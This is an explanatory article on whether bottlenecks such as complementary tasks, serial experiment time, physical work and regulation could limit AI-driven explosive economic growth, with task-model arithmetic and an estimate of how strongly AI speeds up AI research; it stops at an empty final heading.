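# Bottlenecks that could limit AI-driven economic acceleration

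## What an AI-driven growth acceleration is and what counts as a bottleneck

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Statisticians add these up, after removing inflation, as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the planet. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence could make growth about ten times faster, because AI may come to do the work that people now do, including improving AI. Others expect a much smaller change, often because they think something the economy needs will stay slow however capable AI becomes. A bottleneck is an essential input or production step that has no ready substitute and improves slowly, so it limits how fast total output can grow.

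Because growth compounds, an economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, 20 years at 3.5% and 2.6 years at 30%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay sceptical of the faster forecasts, gives 3.5% as the world economy's historical average. The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as gross world product in some year exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. Ten years at that rate would multiply world output almost fourteenfold. *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*, uses a slightly different test of at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. For income per person, that means growth of about 20% a year,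 which would produce about ninety years of progress at the old pace in ten years.

There is no precedent for growth that fast. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, China sustained about 10% a year, and reached about 15% at best, while it was adopting methods that richer countries already had. But they also estimate that growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and Besiroglu takes this as a reason not to dismiss another jump. Clancy, an economist, answers that electricity, the chemical industry and computers each transformed the material world, yet American growth stayed at about 2%. What would make AI different from those technologies?

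### The case for acceleration

*Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked there, describes labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. Investment can add machines and buildings, but it cannot quickly add people. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because a developer could run as many copies of a trained system as the available chips allowed. The copies' output would pay for more chips, and some copies could work on improving chips and AI.

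Growth theory gives a condition for this acceleration. Suppose output is Y = A·K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can increase, now including AI workers. The exponent β is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If a firm can double output by building a second copy of everything it has, β is 1. But a bigger economy also does more research, and any number of factories can use the same idea. So doubling K raises A as well, and output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating whenever β plus the return to research (the growth of technology divided by the growth of the research effort behind it) exceeds 1. They use an estimate of that return by the economist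 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, about 0.32 for the United States, which means β need only exceed 0.68.

Research does keep getting harder, which is the usual objection, but the 0.32 already reflects this. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the finding of Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, and it expects the return to drift towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. The argument fails only if the return or β falls well below its historical value. A bottleneck can lower β, because when production needs something that money cannot buy more of, adding more of everything else raises output by less and less.

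Another argument for faster growth doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if the hardware and electricity to replace one worker cost about $15,000, an economy that invests 20% of its output would add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The $15,000 figure is based on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. With an estimate of 10^16, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices, although chips have a long record of getting cheaper. The calculation also leaves out robots, a large omission because the economy still depends on physical work.

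The loop may also operate within AI research alone. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). This definition concerns only AI progress, and world output could respond to that progress strongly, weakly or after a delay.

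### Complements, substitutes and Amdahl's law

A research project might take 100 days, with 80 days of desk work followed by 20 days in a laboratory. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the desk work were instant, the laboratory work would still take 20 days, so the project would run only five times as fast as before. The general rule, which comes from computer engineering and is called Amdahl's law, is that speeding up the part of a job that takes a share s of its original time can speed up the whole job by at most 1/(1 − s).

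The elasticity falls as desk work gets faster. At the start, a 1% gain in the speed of desk work raises the speed of the project by 0.8%. After the tenfold improvement, the same 1% gain raises it by 0.29%, and after a hundredfold improvement by 0.04%, because desk work by then takes up very little of the project's time.

Economists would call the two kinds of work complements, because plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and even an unlimited supply of one raises output only to a ceiling set by the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can fully replace the other. If the speeds of the two kinds of work are treated as inputs, the 100-day project has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one half. For capital and labour in the American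 economy, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, so these are also complements, though not extreme ones.

Amdahl's law assumes the slow part of a process stays slow, but people can sometimes speed it up. Clancy imagines machines taking over half the tasks involved in invention. If the displaced workers cannot do the other half, invention goes no faster, because the remaining tasks still limit its pace. If they can retrain, each remaining task has twice the staff and the same progress takes half the time. More staff would shorten the laboratory's 20 days only if those days are spent working rather than waiting for cells to grow.

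### Capping output, capping its growth, or delaying it

People who argue about bottlenecks often disagree about what a bottleneck does, and there are at least three possibilities.

A bottleneck can cap the level of output, so that the economy gets richer once and then returns to its old rate of growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all economic inputs, and GDP rises by 19% in total. Spread over two decades, this adds less than one percentage point a year. Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger numbers from a similar model. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, their formula gives a hundredfold rise in output if people still do a tenth of all tasks, and a fourfold rise if they still do half. They assume that machines do the automated tasks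 in practically unlimited quantity, and acknowledge that if AI supplied only nine times the present input, output could rise no more than about tenfold. None of these figures is a forecast, and the gap between 19% and fourfold shows how much the results depend on the assumptions.

A cap on the level of output still allows explosive growth until output reaches the cap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold. Even if output could grow only in step with land, the world economy could grow by 30% a year for almost 18 years before reaching the cap.

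A cap on the growth rate, by contrast, does not limit how high output can eventually go. Clancy gives an example from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in invention, which frees 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks. But each task also needs 1% more hours every year because the easy discoveries have already been made. The two changes cancel, so growth stays at 2% instead of speeding up.

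A bottleneck may also only delay the rise. Delay alone can rule out explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu define it. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread over 80 years, for example, averages about 12% a year, which falls short of their definition. Besiroglu reasonably replies that while a few hard tasks hold output back, unused productivity builds up in the automated ones, so automating the last hard task releases the gain all at once and makes the eventual surge steeper. This works only if the last hard tasks do get automated, and fairly close together in time.

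### Four limits on the acceleration

Four limits matter most for AI, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose a company wants a better drug for a disease that damages the brain over several years.

The company may lack an AI that is good enough at this kind of work, even if AI is extremely capable in other areas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. They think this is more likely in the near term, with gains concentrated in areas where a computer can easily check answers, such as software and mathematics. For example, a system that writes excellent training code may be unable to identify which protein to target.

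Even a sufficiently capable AI may not find a much better drug, because one may not exist. Headroom is the gap between current performance and the best possible performance, and intelligence cannot enlarge it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, no programmer, human or artificial, can do more than double it. Some medicines may be that close to their limit and others are surely far from it, so headroom has to be judged task by task.

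Suppose the better drug exists and the AI has its formula. Someone must still test whether it slows the disease, which takes years if the disease progresses over years. This is serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Clancy gives other examples, such as waiting for crops to grow and having to build a rocket before learning from its explosion. Besiroglu replies that a rich society could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. That would raise throughput, the number of experiments completed per year, and he argues that enough parallel tests can often yield as much information as a series would. He grants that engineers running tests in parallel can't use the results of one design to refine the next. Running a hundred trials at once would greatly help the drug company choose among a hundred candidates, but it wouldn't produce the first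 result any sooner.

The company could skip the trial if it had a good enough theory of the disease, or a good enough simulation of the patient, to calculate what the drug will do. Besiroglu finds it plausible that AI could learn more from past trials and predict toxicity, and that accurate physical simulation could replace some, perhaps many, of the key tests in designing cars, rockets and chips. Clancy calls such replies speculative, and in 2023 they were. The disagreement matters because long experiments slow progress only where reasoning cannot replace them.

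Law, politics and taste can also slow growth, but they are a different kind of limit because they come from decisions, which people can reverse. A drug needs a regulator's approval as well as evidence that it works. People pay to hear live musicians when they could play a better recording at home. Local opposition can stop construction, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 data-centre projects cancelled in the United States for this reason in the first three months of 2026. Such resistance may not last. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and the 1840s, but Erdil and Besiroglu recount that smugglers took both abroad until Parliament abandoned the bans.

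### Nine counterarguments, sorted

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and judge how likely each is to block it once AI can do most or all human tasks.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to last for decades, almost everywhere, against huge incentives |
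| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could still grow a hundredfold or more |
| Automation proceeds slowly | 10–33% | Even a slow transition looks like 30 to 40 years |
| AI stays too unreliable to deploy widely | 10–33% | About a quarter of tasks would have to stay with people, with very poor substitution |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past revisions of GDP show little systematic error |
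| Research proves too hard | 1–10% | Digital workers could multiply without new ideas |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | With a quarter of tasks reserved for people, output still rises about eightfold |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them made labour something that investment could increase |
| Physical laws cap output | 1–10% | Present output is orders of magnitude below those limits |

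The percentages are Erdil and Besiroglu's tentative judgements. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if such AI arrives, which means 33% to 66% on their scale, and they call any estimate under 20% unreasonably low. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of the nine would prevent explosive growth would be between about 9% and 57%. They reach roughly even odds partly by arguing that if one obstacle can be overcome, the others are more likely to be overcome too, because AI that is very good at solving problems would find ways around most of them.

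The review's summary for Epoch AI lists regulation, the possibility that automation takes a century or more, and the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend as the strongest arguments against the review's position. It also allows for a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. The review itself leaves open what robots capable of most physical work would cost, and how much more than a human a superhuman intelligence would be worth. None of the nine objections it covers is specifically about how long experiments take.

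Clancy gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance on the same assumption about AI, compared with Besiroglu's 65%. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than one decisive row of the table. These include materials, training data, occupational licences and growing seasons, none of which would prevent explosive growth alone. The output of industries that avoid these bottlenecks would become cheap, and those industries would soon make up little of GDP. He also thinks that one obstacle can strengthen another. For example, some of Besiroglu's replies on regulation assume very powerful AI, so they would be less convincing if data were hard to gather and AI was less powerful as a result.

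Three years later, the dispute over AI research itself had changed little. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, which measures AI capabilities, reviews the ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out. These include shortages of data, compute and experiments, and skills that do not carry over from AI research to other work. Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration in capabilities.

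## Why the slowest essential task can govern total output

The 19% rise in output that Conversable Economist reports and the fourfold rise that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate come from almost the same equation. In both calculations, AI automates half of the economy's work. They differ in their assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another and what displaced workers do next. The equation comes from the task model, which economists have used to study automation since the 1990s. Most arguments that bottlenecks will keep growth slow depend on some version of this model.

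### Output as a combination of tasks

The model treats output as a combination of many tasks, such as writing software, wiring buildings and nursing patients. In its simplest form the equation is

Y = [a₁·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂·x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and each x is the quantity of one task, with today's values set to 1. Each a is that task's share of today's total cost, so the shares add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), stays the same however scarce or plentiful a task becomes, so economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function.

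In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a fuller version in which either people or machines can do each task. The quantity of a task is m·K + p·L, where K and L are the machines and workers assigned to it, and m and p are the amounts that one machine and one worker produce. Machines can therefore fully replace people within a task, even though the tasks are complements. Firms use whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from people to machines. A multiplier, Z, covers everything else that raises productivity.

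With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents become −1 and the equation shrinks to

Y = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + …)

Suppose AI multiplies the quantity of half the tasks, measured by cost, while the other half continues with the same workers and machines. A tenfold increase raises output to Y = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its original level. A hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98 times, and if AI can do these tasks without limit, output exactly doubles. If AI can do 90% of tasks without limit, output rises tenfold. Amdahl's law gives the same figures, because a task's cost share a, divided by the factor x by which its quantity rises, behaves like the time a step takes once it runs x times as fast.

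When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, making a share s of tasks free multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). At an elasticity of 0.1, making half of all tasks free adds only 8% to output, and making 90% of them free adds 29%. At 0.75, the same changes multiply output by 8 and 1,000. The limit on output may therefore be very high.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, speeding up only some of them can raise output without limit. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in half the tasks raises output about thirtyfold. If people then stopped doing the other half, output would still be 25 times today's.

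Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. This would raise output by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to more than three times its original level at 0.75.

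### When the freed workers move

All the figures so far assume that people and machines do not move to other work. In the software example, the programmers AI replaces effectively produce nothing afterwards. That may be realistic for a year or two, but over decades most of them would find other jobs.

Suppose all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the workers and equipment already in place. Each remaining task then has 1/(1−s) times its previous resources, and the total gain becomes (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression for the special case in which people are equally productive at every task.

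| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks free, inputs stay | 90% free, inputs stay | Half free, inputs move | 90% free, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The numbers are multiples of present output. At an elasticity of 0.5 with inputs that can move, they match the fourfold and hundredfold gains that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate. The formula gives the 19% figure for half of all inputs at an elasticity of 0.2 if nobody moves. If the displaced workers do move, output rises by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.19 at the same elasticity. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 accounts for the rest of the gap between the 19% and fourfold gains.

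Neither assumption about workers is quite right. Only some accountants would make good nurses or electricians after training. Equipment is even harder to reassign, because a computer chip can't help wire a house unless somebody builds a robot around it. A low estimate from this kind of model therefore means little until one knows whether it assumes displaced workers stay idle.

### Why the automated part shrinks

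In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow industries take up a growing share of the economy, a pattern now called Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) shows how automation can cause it. Machines make a product cheaper, but when the elasticity is below 1, people don't buy enough more of it to offset the lower price, so total spending on it falls. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the output of half the tasks cuts their share of spending from 50% to 1%.

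Economic growth is the average growth of all tasks, weighted by their share of spending. Once a task accounts for only 1% of spending, doubling its output again barely raises GDP. As output grew, farming's share of spending fell, and so did manufacturing's in many countries.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and has also written with Tonetti, uses computers as his main illustration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that people today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such remaining steps weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His usual example of a weak link is the rubber seal, called an O-ring, whose failure destroyed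 the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Jones and Tonetti support this with data on income. Computers earned about 3.7% of American business income before the boom of the late 1990s, 4.3% at its height, and about 3.0% most recently. With an elasticity below 1, we would expect the share to fall as computing power gets cheaper. But firms were also giving computers new tasks, which pushes the share up, so this isn't a clean test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the data in 2024, too early for them to show much effect from AI.

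### The argument for a slow acceleration

The argument that weak links will hold back growth works only if the elasticity is below 1, machines improve much faster than people, and people keep doing some essential tasks for a long time.

Aghion and colleagues work out what follows if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People concentrate on fewer tasks, so there is more labour for each one. Growth settles at a steady rate equal to that fraction divided by (1−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth. After a few centuries people do almost none of the tasks, yet they still earn about two-thirds of all income because what they do is scarce. This is one explanation for how a century and a half of automation could have left American growth at about 2%.

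Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. From this and official output data, they infer that machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They point out that a graduate without a computer probably writes essays and inverts matrices no better than a graduate did in 1950.

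They also ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) would have disappeared. So most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at old ones.

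Jones and Tonetti call their ChatGPT measurement "heroic". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1, removing much of the reason to think that machines have improved faster than people. The estimates also changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces an earlier abstract in which the smallest gap in any industry was 5 points a year, compared with 3 by March.

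### The simulated growth paths

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. This loop speeds up growth, while the remaining human tasks hold it back.

In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of American private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

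Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks stay with people for good, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes, and in the fast scenario income becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, and the model produces it only because it leaves out land, energy and raw materials. In the slow scenario, growth in the two cases would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

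Jones and Tonetti also derive a condition for explosive growth when the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. They take the yearly improvement in people's productivity, add the automation rate divided by (1−σ), and divide the sum by the economy's initial growth rate. If the result is above 1, the loop is strong enough for growth to explode even with a constant population. For the slow scenario, the result is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or roughly 1, and the full calculation gives 0.95. For the fast scenario, it is about 2. The historical pattern is thus close to the threshold, and a modest error in the elasticity or the automation rate could put it on either side.

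The paper's main figures have also changed quickly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) treats the early ones, output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100, as typical of what economists expect. Jones's slides from February 2026 contain only one scenario, but his May slides include a fast one, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, dates this to 2040 and says the paper now uses an elasticity of 0.2. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

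### Restrepo's bottleneck work and physical tasks

The economist Pascual Restrepo uses a task model to describe a very different future. Bara (2025) reports in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that Restrepo assumes AI can do any human task given enough computing power. Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the quantity of that task or the value of one more unit of it.

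If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed quantity of any task caps output, so output can keep growing only if that quantity grows too. If the elasticity is exactly 1, output can grow forever on a fixed quantity of the task, but an extra hour of it becomes increasingly valuable. Restrepo also counts this as bottleneck work, so a bottleneck in his sense can slow growth without capping output. In his model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

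Bara changes one assumption by making physical tasks far more expensive to automate than cognitive ones. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people do easily, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. He combines cognitive and physical work with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. If computing power grows by 20% a year and physical work doesn't grow, output grows by 10% a year. Here the physical bottleneck halves the growth rate, but output still grows five times as fast as the American economy has in the past.

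In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The long delay comes from assuming that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, machines would take over physical work after about 27 years. Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate, in which case people keep a share of income indefinitely. He assumes such tasks exist without showing that they do, which seems doubtful, since people do physical work with finite brains and bodies.

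### Whether any human task is essential

Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some kinds of work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport, and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, organised races for them.

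However, a task can be essential without a human having to do it. The two economists give the example of preparing soil, which farmers have always had to do, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. The argument holds only if there are essential tasks that machines cannot take over in any form, or at least not soon.

Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. The prediction depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. It is based largely on extending to physical work the trends in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and in other benchmarks of cognitive work. The post cites two robotics papers as evidence that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. The papers support the idea that robots are improving, but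 they're weak evidence for a date as close as 2030.

The same post makes the better point that households care a great deal about kindergartens, dementia care and sport, but a factory that makes chips or robots needs none of these to double its output. A single CES function for the whole economy cannot represent this difference, because it makes every task essential to all output. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research uses the same all-purpose output as everything else, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows research too.

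If the industries that build machines can do without most human services, they could grow explosively while the rest of the economy doesn't. Baumol's cost disease would then shift spending towards human services, and measured GDP would grow much more slowly than the supply of chips, power and robots. In that case, Jones and Tonetti would be largely right about GDP and Bayesian Investor about industrial capacity.

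A shortage of energy limits output through the same equation as a shortage of nurses, although investment can relieve the energy shortage much sooner. Bayesian Investor therefore goes too far in arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things other than human labour, such as energy.

### How well economists know the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured how easily the tasks in a whole economy can replace one another. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 based on studies of a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour. They cite Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many such studies and favour an average of 0.3. Young's estimates are around 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval's are between 0.5 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range that goes up to 0.87.

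When wages rise, firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform and also automate new ones, and these studies capture both changes together. Jones and Tonetti reason that the elasticity between tasks, which leaves out new automation, must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. This holds within their model, but it gives only an upper limit, and the studies' estimates of that limit differ.

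The competing estimates of the elasticity imply very different gains in output. If AI could do unlimited amounts of half of all tasks and nobody moved to other work, output would rise by 35% at an elasticity of 0.3 and about a hundredfold at 0.87. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and no economy has ever had half of its tasks become a hundred times cheaper within a decade. Assuming the elasticity would stay the same under those conditions is mostly a mathematical convenience.

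The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI may change as adoption spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, treats training AI for a task as a fixed cost, so automation pays off more where there is more of the work to do. In its projection for computer vision, 23% of firms, which account for 60% of all employment, automate by 2035, while the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1. If other kinds of AI follow the same pattern, data from the early years of adoption will overstate how well AI can replace people later. The projection covers only one technology, and the paper estimates training costs from a single fine-tuning experiment, so the result is more a reason for caution about early data than a forecast.

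### Whether automation can outrun the limit

Even a low elasticity (σ) allows fast growth if people's share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough. The limit that human labour places on output rises each year by the automation rate divided by (1−σ). To raise it by 30% a year, machines would have to take over 15% of the remaining human tasks every year at an elasticity of 0.5, or 21% at 0.3. The historical rate is 1.7% in American private business and only 4.2% even in computer manufacturing. Explosive growth would therefore require automation roughly ten times faster than in the past.

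Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result of steady growth no longer holds if automation is fast enough. If machines take over tasks faster than investment can supply new machines, labour stops being the scarce input. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and growth depends on how much output the economy reinvests. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

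Past rates are a weak guide to whether this will happen. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, and Bayesian Investor argues that general-purpose AI has since broken the old trend. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to the date when capable robots arrive. By contrast, the experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

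The arrival date still makes a large difference in the model. If machines went from doing 81% of tasks in 2023 to 99% in 2030, the ceiling on output would rise 67-fold even at an elasticity of 0.3. Output would take until after 2030 to reach the new ceiling, because the economy would first have to build the robots, chips and power stations to do that work.

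## How strongly AI speeds up the inputs to AI

AI could make automation fast enough for explosive growth by speeding up AI research, since better systems help build better successors. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback must be for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that it is now a little over half that strong, but replacing one of their inputs with another published figure would make it strong enough.

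### From better algorithms to better AI and back

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700.

When algorithms improve, a developer can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model can then do more of the research that leads to the next improvement. Working against this loop, each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. A standard equation from growth economics combines the two forces:

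g = R^p / A^d

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and g is its growth rate. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and the computing power used for experiments. The exponent p measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent d measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

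Suppose efficiency rises by 1% and this makes models c% more capable. If each 1% gain in capability raises research effort by e%, effort rises by e × c percent. The top of the fraction then grows by p × e × c percent and the bottom by d percent. Growth speeds up if the top gains more than the bottom, which means

r × e × c > 1

where r = p/d is the return to research. This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate. If it is below 1, growth slows down unless something outside the loop keeps increasing. AI can therefore improve very quickly without meeting the condition, as long as companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips.

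All three numbers can change as AI improves, so meeting the condition today might produce only a short burst of faster progress. This could happen, for instance, if AI speeds up work on some algorithms that soon have little room left to improve.

### Fifteen percent per point

Researchers can estimate r without measuring p and d separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since the two growth rates are equal, r is 1.

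The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. Defining capability as the exponential of the ECI score gives an elasticity c of about 6.5. A different scale would change c and e in opposite directions, leaving their product unchanged.

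With r at 1 and c at 6.5, the condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

AI progress appears to have delivered less than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% a point, while an average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

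### Which inputs are guesses

The least certain number is e, the effect of capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. The 9% depends on employees' own estimates of how much Claude helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues say are very likely too high. The survey also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap comes from a different model.

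A fourfold gain for engineers also raises research effort less than fourfold, because research needs computing as well as people. By one cited estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight in research effort is also a third, quadrupling labour raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

Another way to estimate e gives a similarly low value. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor that compares better AI with more of it. Older studies put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3, so e would reach 0.15 only if running AI researchers took up at least half of all research spending. No company publishes this share, but it is probably still small.

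But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% a point, which is enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think e is probably rising.

The return to research is also uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Estimates for the whole development process include 3.5-fold and tenfold gains a year. With the tenfold figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. Now that AI agents do so much coding, research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the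 threshold.

Of the three numbers, only c has much data behind it. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is most useful for showing what needs to be measured, and it gives little reason to be confident that the loop is still too weak.

### What the laboratories report

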